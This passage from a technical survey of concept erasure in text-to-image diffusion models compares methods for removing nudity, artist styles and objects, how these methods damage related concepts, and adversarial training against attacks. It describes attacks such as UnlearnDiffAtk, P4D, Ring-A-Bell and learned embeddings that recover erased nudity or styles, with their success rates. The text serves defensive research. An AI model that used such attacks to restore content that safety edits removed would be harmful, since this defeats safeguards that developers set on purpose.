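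The results differ for narrow targets. When removing the anime character Son Goku, UCE left him in 1 of 100 pictures and kept three other cartoon characters recognisable 95.33% of the time. GEM also left him in 1 picture but kept the others recognisable only 77% of the time, while ESD left him in 2 and kept the others recognisable 70.67% of the time. For Albert Einstein, GEM preserved other public figures best, at 83% against 77.33% for UCE and 54.67% for ESD. A loss that redirects words seems to suit a target with a name and a fixed look. Nudity has no single name, and a twelve-second edit to the text projections has little effect on it.

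Some erasure methods are hard or impossible to use with newer architectures. Grebe and colleagues left UCE out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3 because adapting it wasn't trivial. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) does use UCE as a baseline, because it needs no retraining and works on any model with linear cross-attention projections. The paper describes MACE as unusable on autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece and have no denoising schedule for MACE to train on.

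In a broader test, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) evaluated five existing erasure methods on 206 concepts, from dogs to company logos, using some prompts that name the concept and others that only describe it. One prompt for Van Gogh mentions Arles, starry nights, cypress trees and thick brushwork, but not the painter. Most of the methods did well when the prompt named the concept and noticeably worse when it only described it. Most also preserved random concepts better than concepts similar to the erased one. FID usually stayed as good as the original model's or improved. The edited models also drew men and white people more often than the original did, to varying degrees.

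The "starry night painting" failure of 2023 was an early case of the same problem. Two methods from May 2026 modify the closed-form approach. *Empty SPACE* solves UCE's objective repeatedly and returns a sparse matrix. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* replaces the text vectors with cross-attention outputs from denoising, partly to catch variations of a concept that the developer's list of phrases omits.

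## Protecting the rest of the model, 2023 to 2026

Training with a loss term that erases another concept also changes weights the model uses to generate Monet-style pictures, even though the term contains nothing about Monet. Some damage is therefore expected, and the practical question is which concepts it affects.

### Which concepts suffer

In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured how erasing one concept affected each of many others. They erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 200 pictures of each of the other concepts before and after the edit, and compared the CLIP scores. The scores fell a lot for "naked", "men", "women" and "person", but barely changed for "bamboo" and "garbage truck". When they erased "garbage truck" instead, the scores fell for "boat", "car" and "bus".

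Closeness in meaning evidently matters, but the same paper found that a concept's similarity to "nudity" in the text-embedding space did not correlate with its drop in CLIP score. A developer therefore can't use this similarity to list the vulnerable concepts in advance. After "naked", the most similar concept was the empty prompt, which had the smallest drop. "A photo" and "president" were both close to "nudity", but their scores fell by different amounts.

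The empty prompt is a doubtful example because it gives CLIP no words to match, so its CLIP score would hardly change even if the images did. When Bui and colleagues compared the two models' outputs directly, neutral prompts fell in the middle of the range, and "women" and "men" were again among the more sensitive concepts.

The damage is easiest to see when the erased concept has close neighbours. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased single dog breeds and flowers with nine earlier methods. Removing the Chesapeake Bay retriever cut accuracy on other breeds from 100% to between 42% and 74%, and the method that scored 74% left the retriever recognisable in 84% of its pictures. SPM, which adds small adapters to the model, cut accuracy on other breeds to 60% but barely changed the CLIP score, from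 34.97 to 34.96, presumably because a dog of the wrong breed still matches its caption well enough.

### From a fixed list to a search

The simplest remedy is to fix in advance what the edit must not change. UCE's list of retained concepts does this, as does the penalty on unconditional drift in All but One. A common form for fine-tuning protects a neutral prompt $n$, such as "a photo" or the empty prompt, which also serves as the anchor. Leaving out the latent and the time step, the loss is

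$$\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(c)-\epsilon_W(n)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(n)-\epsilon_W(n)\rVert^2$$

Protecting a prompt that erasure barely affects does little to preserve other concepts, because its preservation term stays near zero and contributes little gradient while "woman" or "bus" deteriorates. Bui and colleagues tested this by erasing "garbage truck" with different protected prompts, and found that protecting "road" limited the damage to other concepts better than protecting the empty prompt. When they erased "nudity", protecting "person" worked much better than protecting a neutral prompt.

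Their own method, adversarial preservation, chooses the protected concept by search. At each training step it looks for the concept $r$ that the edit has changed most and protects that one:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\max_{r\in R}\;\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(c)-\epsilon_W(n)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(r)-\epsilon_W(r)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The erasure term doesn't contain $r$, so the inner maximisation acts only on the preservation term. Words are discrete, so there is no gradient from "truck" to "bus". Bui and colleagues first searched the embedding space without restriction, but the search soon collapsed to embeddings that produced only a background in the object's colours. They then gave each word in a vocabulary an adjustable weight and used the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which turns the weights into a differentiable approximation of choosing one word. Each training step makes two small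 adjustments to the weights to increase the preservation error, then updates the model once to reduce the whole loss.

The vocabulary is a list of 3,000 common English words. To save computation, the search covers only the 100 words whose embeddings are closest to the target's (50 for nudity). This shortcut is odd because the paper had already shown that embedding similarity is a poor guide to damage. The shortlist for "parachute" includes "helicopter" and "tent", but also "fourth" and "modest". The words the search selects can be just as strange. In one run, the most affected word for "garbage truck" changed from "truck" to "title" to "morning" to "great", although the pictures these words produced changed only gradually.

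In the main test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten object classes at once and ran a classifier on 500 pictures per class. With their method, the classifier recognised the remaining five classes in 55.2% of pictures, down from 78.0% before the edit. The figure for Concept Ablation, the best of the earlier methods, was 44.2%. For UCE it was 23.4%, although its developers had reported 79.8% when they erased one class at a time. In a separate run, lengthening the search from two weight adjustments per step to eight lowered recognition of the remaining classes from 63.8% to 54.1%.

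On nudity, the method improved both erasure and preservation, so the better preservation didn't come just from a gentler edit. Exposed body parts appeared in 1.70% of I2P pictures, against 2.36% for ESD, and FID was 15.52 against 17.14. For artist styles, UCE stayed closer to the original pictures of the artists it was meant to keep (an LPIPS of 0.40 against 0.47).

### Choosing a nearer anchor

A preservation term counteracts damage that the erasure term causes. Choosing an anchor concept closer to the erased concept can make the erasure term cause less damage to begin with, because training then has to change the model less.

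Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how erasing one concept affects others, using 25 object classes in five families, such as dogs and vehicles. They erased one class from each family, with seven anchors in turn: a synonym, two close relatives, the name of the family, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. Most of the damage stayed within the erased class's family, whichever anchor they used. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time and which almost any edit harmed further. Erasing one class could also harm a second class more than erasing the second harmed the first.

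Synonym anchors did the least damage but barely erased the target. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five families, the anchor that preserved the most was a close relative of the target, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the method in the same paper, searches for such an anchor automatically:

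$$\min_{\Delta}\;\max_{a}\;\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(c)-\epsilon_W(a)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{W+\Delta}(a)-\epsilon_W(a)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The same concept $a$ is now both the anchor and the concept to protect. Maximising the erasure term rules out synonyms, whose predictions are too similar to the target's. Maximising the preservation term favours a concept that the edit is disturbing, usually one related to the target, because the edit mostly damages related concepts. The formula doesn't require $a$ to be close to the target, and the erasure term favours distant concepts, so the method relies on the preservation term to keep the search nearby. In practice $a$ is a mixture of a few words. During the erasure of nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

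Bui and colleagues repeated the test in which five of the ten classes must be erased. "Erased" is the share of target pictures for which the classifier's top prediction is not the target, and "kept" is the share of other pictures that it classifies correctly. The FID and CLIP scores are based on 30,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Erased (%) | Kept (%) | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.0 | 78.0 | 16.1 | 26.4 |
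| ESD | 95.5 | 41.2 | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 100 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 25.8 |
| MACE | 99.3 | 47.4 | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6 | 55.2 | 16.3 | 26.1 |
| AGE | 98.1 | 73.6 | 16.1 | 26.0 |

AGE scored half a point lower than adversarial preservation on erasure but 18 points higher on preserving everything else. The paper's text also reports the best CLIP score for AGE, but its table puts adversarial preservation ahead by 0.1. For artist styles, AGE preserved other artists slightly better but erased the target slightly less.

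FID barely reflects how well a model still generates the objects that were not erased. AGE and adversarial preservation differ by 0.2 in FID, which nobody would notice in the images, yet one of them generates the remaining objects far more reliably.

### Comparing pictures from the same seed

Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024), in *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, proposed a measure that compares individual pictures. Take a prompt $r$ that has nothing to do with the target and a random seed $g$, which fixes the starting noise. Generate one picture with the frozen model and one with the edited model, and compute the LPIPS distance between them. The average over many prompts and seeds is the integrity score:

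$$I=\mathbb{E}_{r,g}\;\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G_W(r,g),\,G_{W+\Delta}(r,g)\big)$$

The LPIPS distance between images generated before and after the edit is 0 if the edit changed nothing. Hong and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison in 2023 using SSIM.

Because FID summarises a whole set of pictures, it can hide damage to a small group. Suppose one test picture in a thousand is a Vermeer, and the edit shifts all the Vermeers by the same amount in feature space. The mean of the whole set then shifts by a thousandth of that amount, and FID squares this shift, which reduces the factor to a millionth. The integrity score averages distances without squaring them, so the factor stays at a thousandth, and a developer concerned about Vermeer can compute the score on Vermeer prompts alone. FID can also miss changes in composition because it ignores which picture belongs to which prompt.

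Schioppa and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh can damage Vermeer without worsening FID. They used a text-to-image model that they had trained themselves, which had an FID of 9.21 before the edit. EraseDiff, which trains on retained pictures and gives the target a uniform noise distribution to predict, ended with an FID of 9.0 but visibly damaged Vermeer. Their own method, OVW (for "overwrite"), also had an FID of 9.0 but left Vermeer largely intact. The integrity score, which is lower when there is less damage, was 0.21 for EraseDiff and 0.08 for OVW, with a variance of at most 0.02 between runs. The mismatch between FID and the actual result was worse when the target was cats. EraseDiff lowered FID to 8.3, better than the original model, although 88% of the cat prompts still produced cats.

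The integrity score has the opposite weakness, because a new picture can be just as good as the old one and still be far from it in LPIPS. In one of the paper's examples, grass appearing under a frog raised the distance. A high score shows that the model has changed, but someone has to look at the pictures to find out whether they got worse.

Training directly on the integrity score takes a lot of computation, as does any loss on finished pictures, so Schioppa and colleagues instead use the squared difference between the edited and frozen models' noise predictions on retained prompts, multiplied by 10. When only generated pictures were available for retention, this loss gave an FID 1.4 to 3.9 points lower than the ordinary training loss on the same pictures, depending on the target.

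When the target was Van Gogh and the anchor was a plain grey background, Vermeer's paintings kept their content but came out in greyscale without further protection. OVW therefore alternates between general retained prompts and 256 "help" prompts that resemble the target, here mostly other painters' works. The help prompts deliberately excluded Vermeer, so protecting some painters evidently protected another. Better preservation came with weaker erasure in another experiment, where the target was a celebrity. After OVW, the model still produced the celebrity's face for 10.9% of prompts, compared with 5.5% after Selective Amnesia, the older method that OVW modifies.

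### Benign content that appears alongside the target

Erasing a concept can also remove content that often appears with it. Stars appear in many of Van Gogh's pictures, so an edit that erases his style can remove them too, although they can't stand in for it as a neighbouring style such as Monet's can. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call such content CARE. They chose one example for each target: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for tench, a fish.

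The CARE score is the share of images generated from prompts containing a benign concept in which CLIP ranks that concept above 80 object names from COCO. Two of the methods compared, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, train against prompts or embeddings that make the model generate the target concept again.

| Method | Nudity: "person" | Van Gogh: "stars" | Tench: "freshwater" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
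| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

STEREO lost the most overall. After it erased nudity, the model could hardly draw a recognisable person, clothed or not. AdvUnlearn had the second-largest loss on nudity, although its FID of 15.53 was only slightly above the original model's 14.12. MACE kept people but lost the stars, even though its FID was better than the original model's. These losses were large, even though the methods mostly performed respectably on COCO captions.

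Kim and colleagues' ReCARE builds its list of words to protect from pictures of the target. It uses CLIP to find the words that best match those pictures and keeps the most frequent ones. It then groups the words by their embeddings, drops the groups closest to and furthest from the target, and prunes what is left. The preservation term is again a squared error against the frozen model, on prompts such as "a photo of" followed by a protected word. The erasure term subtracts the target's direction from the frozen model's prediction for the protected words and uses the result as the anchor prediction.

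The pruning matters because a list that still contains words like "naked" also protects the target concept. Without any filtering, the CARE score for nudity fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and the success rate of one attack rose from 11% to 27%. On Van Gogh, the full method raised FID from 14.12 to 16.24, a larger increase than most of the methods it beat produced.

These scores need some caution because there is only one benign concept per target, and a method can do well by failing to erase anything. AGE scored 0.95 for "freshwater", but its model still drew tench in 63.8% of pictures without any attack. The paper also gives AGE two different scores for nudity, 0.79 and 0.56. As a check, Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, and claimed that the ranking of methods stayed the same, but in their numbers AdvUnlearn went from second-worst to best. Human counts of the benign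 objects correlated closely with the CLIP scores (0.905), so the big losses are probably real, but small differences between methods mean little.

### Close or distant anchors

Bui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both favour a relative that isn't a synonym. How near the relative should be is less settled, and the tench result shows the danger of going too near. *Fantastic Targets* reported 98.1% erasure on a set of classes that includes tench. If AGE's search settles on another fish, though, the edited model may go on drawing something that a classifier takes for a tench. (Kim and colleagues don't give a cause, and their settings may simply have differed.)

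Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by screening candidate relatives with a language model. They reject any candidate that fits too well with words people associate with the target, and prefer one that reads naturally in the target's place. On nine objects, with a closed-form editing method, their anchors left the target recognisable in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 35.6% for generic anchors such as "sky". Accuracy on close neighbours was about 92% with both kinds of anchor. Their system also adds the unused relatives to the list of protected concepts, so these results aren't due to the anchor alone. On celebrities, using screened anchors instead of "a person" raised the combined score for erasure and retention from 82.0 to 88.0 with one editing method, but lowered it from 87.3 to 86.3 with MACE.

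Other researchers still try the broader category first. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a training-free method for flow-matching models, uses "a painting" for every artist. For objects, it uses a broader term if an obvious one exists, and otherwise a clearly different member of the same category.

The wording of the anchor may matter less when the edited model doesn't have to imitate it. In *TEA* (2026), which edits the text encoder, anchors only mark the safe side of a boundary. Its original anchors for nudity named replacements such as robes and swimwear. Using anchors that deleted the offending word instead raised the average attack success rate from 1.14% to 2.50%, a small change in absolute terms.

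People often keep training a model after it has been edited, and this can bring the target back. Distance may help here too, since an edit that moved Van Gogh a long way might take more training to undo. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence usually cited for how edits survive fine-tuning doesn't isolate the anchor's effect. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities with each of seven methods and then fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. Recognition of the erased faces rose from 14% to 95% with ESD and from 4% to 39% with MACE, but stayed below 1% with UCE. These methods differ in which weights they change and how they change them, as well as in their anchors.

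The choice of which weights to edit can by itself make a large difference to whether an erased concept returns. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Van Gogh's style came back after fine-tuning when ESD-u had erased it, but not when ESD-x had. Both variants use the same loss and push towards the same target, so the anchor can't explain the difference. The paper attributes it to ordinary fine-tuning updating the same weights that ESD-u changes, which can directly reverse the erasure. A proper test of anchor distance would use the same method, edit the same weights, vary only the anchor, and then fine-tune each edited model on the same pictures.

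## Training against adversarial prompts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers found that learned text embeddings could bring back concepts that noise-matching losses had apparently erased, because the model's cross-attention layers accept any vector, not just encoded training prompts. In the two-dimensional example, suppose ESD reaches zero loss, so the edited model predicts $(-0.4, 0.1)$ for "Van Gogh". It might still predict $(0.7, 0.1)$ for some other embedding, and that prediction is very close to the original $(0.8, 0.1)$. Anyone who finds that embedding can recover most of the Van Gogh style.

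### A search inside the loss

One answer is to look for such embeddings during training and erase the concept under them too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write this as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;L_{\text{erase}}(\Delta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c')-\epsilon_W(z_t,c)\rVert^2$$

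The inner problem holds the weights fixed and searches for the embedding $c'$ under which the concept is strongest, meaning that the edited model's prediction is closest to the frozen model's prediction for the target. The outer problem then holds that embedding fixed and updates the weights. In the example, the inner loss is 1.44 for "Van Gogh" and 0.01 for the other embedding, so the search selects the other embedding. If ESD's target stays at $(-0.4, 0.1)$, the outer loss there is 1.21, which training can then reduce.

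Adversarial training comes from image classification, where the attacker usually maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Here the two losses differ, because the attacker tries to match the model's prediction from before erasure while the defender aims for ESD's negatively guided prediction. The attacker's search for embeddings is also far from exhaustive, since it takes a limited number of gradient steps against a model that keeps changing. A low loss therefore means that the model resists the embeddings this search can find, but another attack may find others.

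### One training step of AdvUnlearn

Each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 training steps starts with an attack. To erase nudity, the program puts a new random vector in front of the embedded word and adjusts the vector in 30 small gradient steps to reduce the inner loss. It computes the ESD loss, with $\eta=1$, for this longer prompt. It then adds a squared-error preservation term for five prompts drawn from a retained set, with a coefficient of 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects, and updates the weights once.

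The retained set has 243 prompts, each consisting of "a photo of" and the name of an object. GPT-4 first removes any prompt that seems likely to produce nudity. The versions that Zhang and colleagues tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show why the set is needed and why AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder rather than the noise predictor. They tested these versions with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a few extra tokens to put in front of an ordinary prompt.

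| Loss | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Noise predictor | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with attack | Noise predictor | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| ESD with attack and retained prompts | Noise predictor | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| ESD with attack and retained prompts | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Adding the attack to ESD made the noise predictor more robust but seriously degraded ordinary images. Adding retained prompts restored most of the image quality but removed most of the extra robustness. With both additions, only training the text encoder gave reasonable robustness and image quality. But plain ESD on the text encoder had already reached 3.52% without any adversarial search, though it severely damaged the model. The comparison doesn't include a text encoder trained with retained prompts but no attack,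 so it isn't clear how much of the final robustness comes from the search and how much from training the text encoder instead of the noise predictor.

The choice of retained prompts also had a large effect on attack success. With the same number of unfiltered prompts built from ImageNet classes, attack success was 51.41% instead of 21.13%, while FID hardly changed. Raising the weight of the preservation term from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 28.2 to 30.0 but raised attack success from about 13% to 37%.

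Because the text encoder is a separate component, a developer can move a trained encoder into another model that uses the same kind. This transfer lowered attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, which is less closely related to the original model.

### Receler, RACE and STEREO

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) came out before AdvUnlearn and has nearly the same inner loss. It appends extra vectors to the target's embedding and trains them to reproduce the frozen model's prediction for the target. Its outer problem differs in that it freezes all the original weights and inserts a small module, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers add only 0.37% to the size of the noise predictor, and they learn to steer the predictor's output towards ESD's target.

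Receler protects other content by location instead of by a list of prompts. When the target is "car", the frozen model's attention maps show roughly where in the latent the word has an effect. A penalty pushes the erasers' output towards zero everywhere else, so the road and the sky should stay as they were. (This suits a car better than a painting style, which covers the whole canvas.)

Huang and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time, on ten everyday classes, using paraphrases such as a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane". With erasers alone, a detector found the erased class in 34.9% of pictures. Adding the adversarial search reduced this to 20.9%, but recognition of the other classes fell from 77.4% to 76.2%. Adding the location penalty as well brought the figures to 17.6% and 82.1%, both better than with erasers alone.

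RACE, the method of Kim, Min and Yang, in *R.A.C.E*, searches after the text encoder instead of before it. It adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to the encoded target, changing no entry by more than 0.1, and chooses $\delta$ so that the edited model predicts the sampled noise $n$ well on a latent of the target:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.1}\;\lVert n-\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c+\delta)\rVert^2$$

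A low inner loss means that the model can still denoise a picture of the target under this embedding. The search uses one time step, which saves a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues had found that an attack at a single time step was enough to recover nudity from an ESD model. The outer loss is ESD's, with $c+\delta$ as the edited model's input and the target prediction unchanged, so the model learns to treat all embeddings in a small box around "Van Gogh" as it treats the name itself.

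RACE's basic loss has no preservation term, and its side effects depended on the concept. For Van Gogh, RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 36% under ESD to 4%, while FID rose from 19.16 to 20.65. For nudity, the success rate fell from 80% to 47%, but FID rose from 18.88 to 25.16. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because, like ESD, they trained different layers for styles and for nudity. Penalising changes to the weights lowered the nudity model's FID only to 24.42 and raised the attack's success rate to 62%.

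STEREO also alternates between finding adversarial embeddings and erasing them, and like RACE it trains the noise predictor, according to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. That paper tests all three methods on erasing nudity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 142 prompts from I2P. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 47% of cases against RACE, 42.25% against Receler and 30.99% against STEREO. The FID was 14.05 for the unedited model, 14.10 for Receler, 15.70 for STEREO and 16.05 for RACE.

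The figures are less comparable than they look. The paper reports 1.10% for Receler under Ring-A-Bell, which is impossible with a set of 142, where one success would be 0.70% and two would be 1.41%. The number matches Receler's own paper, which evidently used a different set. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Receler and STEREO with UnlearnDiffAtk on the same base model and found attack success rates of 64.79% and 14.08%, respectively. The two methods rank in the same order as before, but the gap between them is more than four times as large.

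### AEGIS and the choice of target

The methods described so far search for a better input to the edited model but keep ESD's training target. Li and colleagues argue that the target is also flawed. After erasing "nudity" with ESD, they found that the model's noise prediction had changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked", but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". In their view, a single word is peripheral to the concept, so subtracting its direction leaves much of the rest intact.

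AEGIS therefore learns a second embedding, $c'$, from which it builds the target. The search makes the frozen model's prediction for $c'$ close to two things at once, the frozen model's prediction for the original word and the edited model's current prediction for it. Li and colleagues expect this to bring $c'$ near the centre of the concept. The new target is

$$\epsilon_W(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_W(z_t,c')-\epsilon_W(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

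In the running example, if the frozen model predicts $(0.7, 0.3)$ for $c'$, the target changes from $(-0.4, 0.1)$ to $(-0.3, -0.1)$. Training now also pushes against the second coordinate, which training on the name "Van Gogh" would have left unchanged.

Changing the target made attacks much less successful, even without adversarial inputs in training. With ESD on nudity, it reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.05% to 26.06%. With AdvUnlearn applied to the noise predictor, it reduced the rate from 64.79% to 5.63%. Neither result comes with image quality scores, so the models may simply have become worse at generating images.

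AEGIS also drops retained prompts, partly because the choice of prompts affects the result so much and partly because training on them can reintroduce the erased concept. AdvUnlearn's experiments with different prompt sets support the concern about prompt choice. AEGIS instead penalises the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. The gradient of that penalty is $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$, which points away from the original model.

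This gradient can conflict with the erasure gradient $g_e$. If their inner product is negative, an erasure step would carry the weights further from where they started. AEGIS then removes some of the part responsible:

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_e=(-2,3)$, AEGIS's corrected gradient with $\omega=1$ is $(0,3)$, so the model can move only along the second axis. With $\omega=0.5$ it is $(-1,3)$. Training adjusts $\omega$ and keeps it small at first, because an edit that could never leave the starting point would erase nothing. AEGIS applies no correction if the inner product of $g_r$ and $g_e$ isn't negative.

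Distance between weights is a poor proxy for distance between images, which is a weakness of the method. Li and colleagues prove that their update reduces the erasure loss, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a deep network isn't convex. The method's FID is a better argument for it. After erasing nudity, the FID was 17.43, lower than ESD's 18.18.

### S-GRACE and the cost of the search

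A good attack takes a lot of computation because the inner loss is an average over time steps and noise samples, and every sample needs a forward and backward pass through the noise predictor. S-GRACE tested the effect of using fewer samples by running ten attack steps on ESD models that were only partly trained to erase a concept. With 100, 10 and 1 samples, the resulting images had average CLIP scores of 26.22, 24.97 and 23.79 for the target concept. The single-sample search found embeddings that represented the concept less well, and erasing under those embeddings would leave more of the concept behind.

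S-GRACE keeps the single sample and adds a term that rewards similarity to the target in the text encoder's space. Writing $T$ for the original encoder and $n$ for the noise, the inner loss is

$$\lVert n-\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c')\rVert^2+\lambda\,\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(T(c),T(c'))\big)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The extra term raised the CLIP score to 24.73, closing about 80% of the gap between one sample and ten. On a second measure, which compares the pictures with those from the full search, it closed only about 20%.

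Even so, the term greatly affected how well the finished model resisted attack. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity for 73.94% of prompts without the term ($\lambda=0$), 12.68% with $\lambda=0.1$, and 37.32% with $\lambda=0.5$. A developer erasing a new concept can't assume that 0.1 will be the right value.

The outer loss trains only the text encoder and doesn't use the noise predictor. It pushes the new encoding of each adversarial embedding away from the original encoding of "nudity" while keeping it fairly close to the original encoding of that embedding. These aims conflict because the search selects embeddings that resemble the target, and the compromise acts as an automatically chosen anchor. A squared penalty also keeps the encodings of 16 keywords close to their originals. GPT-4 generates these keywords, which name things that often appear with the target but aren't part of it, much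 like the co-occurring content that ReCARE protects.

Training consists of four rounds, each with eight adversarial embeddings, ten attack steps per embedding and 50 updates to the encoder. It uses 320 attack steps in total, compared with AdvUnlearn's 30,000, and takes four minutes.

### Robustness, clean quality and compute

The next table gives before-and-after results for nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. The attack uses 142 nudity prompts, so 21.13% means 30 successes, 12.68% means 18 and 8.45% means 12. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

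| Method | Attack success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 100 → 21.13 | 16.70 → 19.34 | 31.1 → 29.0 |
| AEGIS | 100 → 8.45 | 16.7 → 17.43 | 31.1 → 30.3 |
| S-GRACE | 100 → 12.68 | 14.05 → 15.01 | 31.34 → 29.44 |

AEGIS has the best results here on attack success and the smallest changes in the other two scores, though each row comes from the method's own developers. The FIDs in the last row aren't directly comparable with the others because the unedited model itself scores differently in that paper. (In the AEGIS paper, AdvUnlearn's row combines the attack success of the noise-predictor version with the FID and CLIP score of the text-encoder version, which makes AdvUnlearn look much weaker than it is.)

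All three methods made pictures match their captions somewhat less well. The scores probably understate the damage because they average over everyday captions and can miss problems. In the CARE test, for example, AdvUnlearn and STEREO had trouble drawing people.

Image quality suffered much less when the concept was Van Gogh's style. AdvUnlearn reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 100% to 2%, while FID rose only from 16.70 to 16.96 and the CLIP score fell from 31.1 to 30.8. In S-GRACE's 50-prompt comparison, the same attack never succeeded against S-GRACE, Receler or STEREO. Broader concepts were harder to erase, and S-GRACE still produced harmful images for 37.62% of the attacked violence prompts and 73.47% of the attacked prompts about illegal activity.

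AdvUnlearn took 78.57 seconds per training step on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, or nearly 22 hours for one concept. A faster version with a single attack step took 12.13 seconds per step, or about three and a half hours in total, but attack success rose from 21.13% to 28.87%. S-GRACE, at four minutes, is much faster than both, even if different hardware accounts for some of the gap. This difference determines whether adversarial training is practical for a developer with hundreds of artists to erase.

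### How far the test differs from the training

A model trained against an attack should do well against the same attack, so its robustness score depends on which attack is used to test it. AdvUnlearn, Receler and AEGIS train against the loss used by P4D, one of the standard test attacks. RACE and S-GRACE use the sampled noise instead, which is closer to UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang and colleagues chose UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test because its loss differs from AdvUnlearn's. Its success rate was 21.13%, compared with 19.72% for P4D.

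AdvUnlearn's training attack closely resembles UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack used to test it. Both use the model's gradients, and UnlearnDiffAtk puts its learned tokens in front of the prompt, where AdvUnlearn puts its training vector. Attack success was 36.63% when Zhang and colleagues trained with a vector that replaced the prompt, and 45.07% when they added the vector to the prompt rather than placing it in front. They take this as evidence that a prefix makes for better training, but some of the advantage may come from matching the test attack.

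Ring-A-Bell is a more independent test because it builds prompts from CLIP without access to the edited model. It is also a weaker attack against most of these models, so a low score on it is weaker evidence of robustness. AEGIS let through 3.52% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 12.06% of P4D's.

The hardest test for AdvUnlearn was an attack that supplies a learned embedding instead of ordinary tokens, exploiting the same kind of weakness that researchers had found in 2023. It recovered nudity for 39.44% of prompts and Van Gogh's style for 28%, compared with 2% for Van Gogh's style under UnlearnDiffAtk. S-GRACE's developers say their model is also vulnerable to this attack. A web service that accepts only text can keep users from submitting embeddings, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can supply any vector or start from an adversarial image.

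## Reference images and perceptual distance, 2024 to 2026

Losses that compare predictions under a prompt have to cover every prompt that might bring back an erased concept, such as Van Gogh's style, and nobody can list them all. From 2024, several groups used images to describe the concept instead, which avoids guessing the words. However, a loss that simply pushes the model away from a Van Gogh painting of a wheat field will also make the model worse at generating wheat fields.

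Comparing images doesn't always require generating them, because each noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean picture. As Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show, the two errors are proportional in an ordinary diffusion model:

$$\lVert x_0-\hat x_0\rVert^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2$$

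The usual squared error becomes a distance from the training image if that image is suitably chosen, and computing it still takes only one pass through the network.

### Pairs of pictures in DUO

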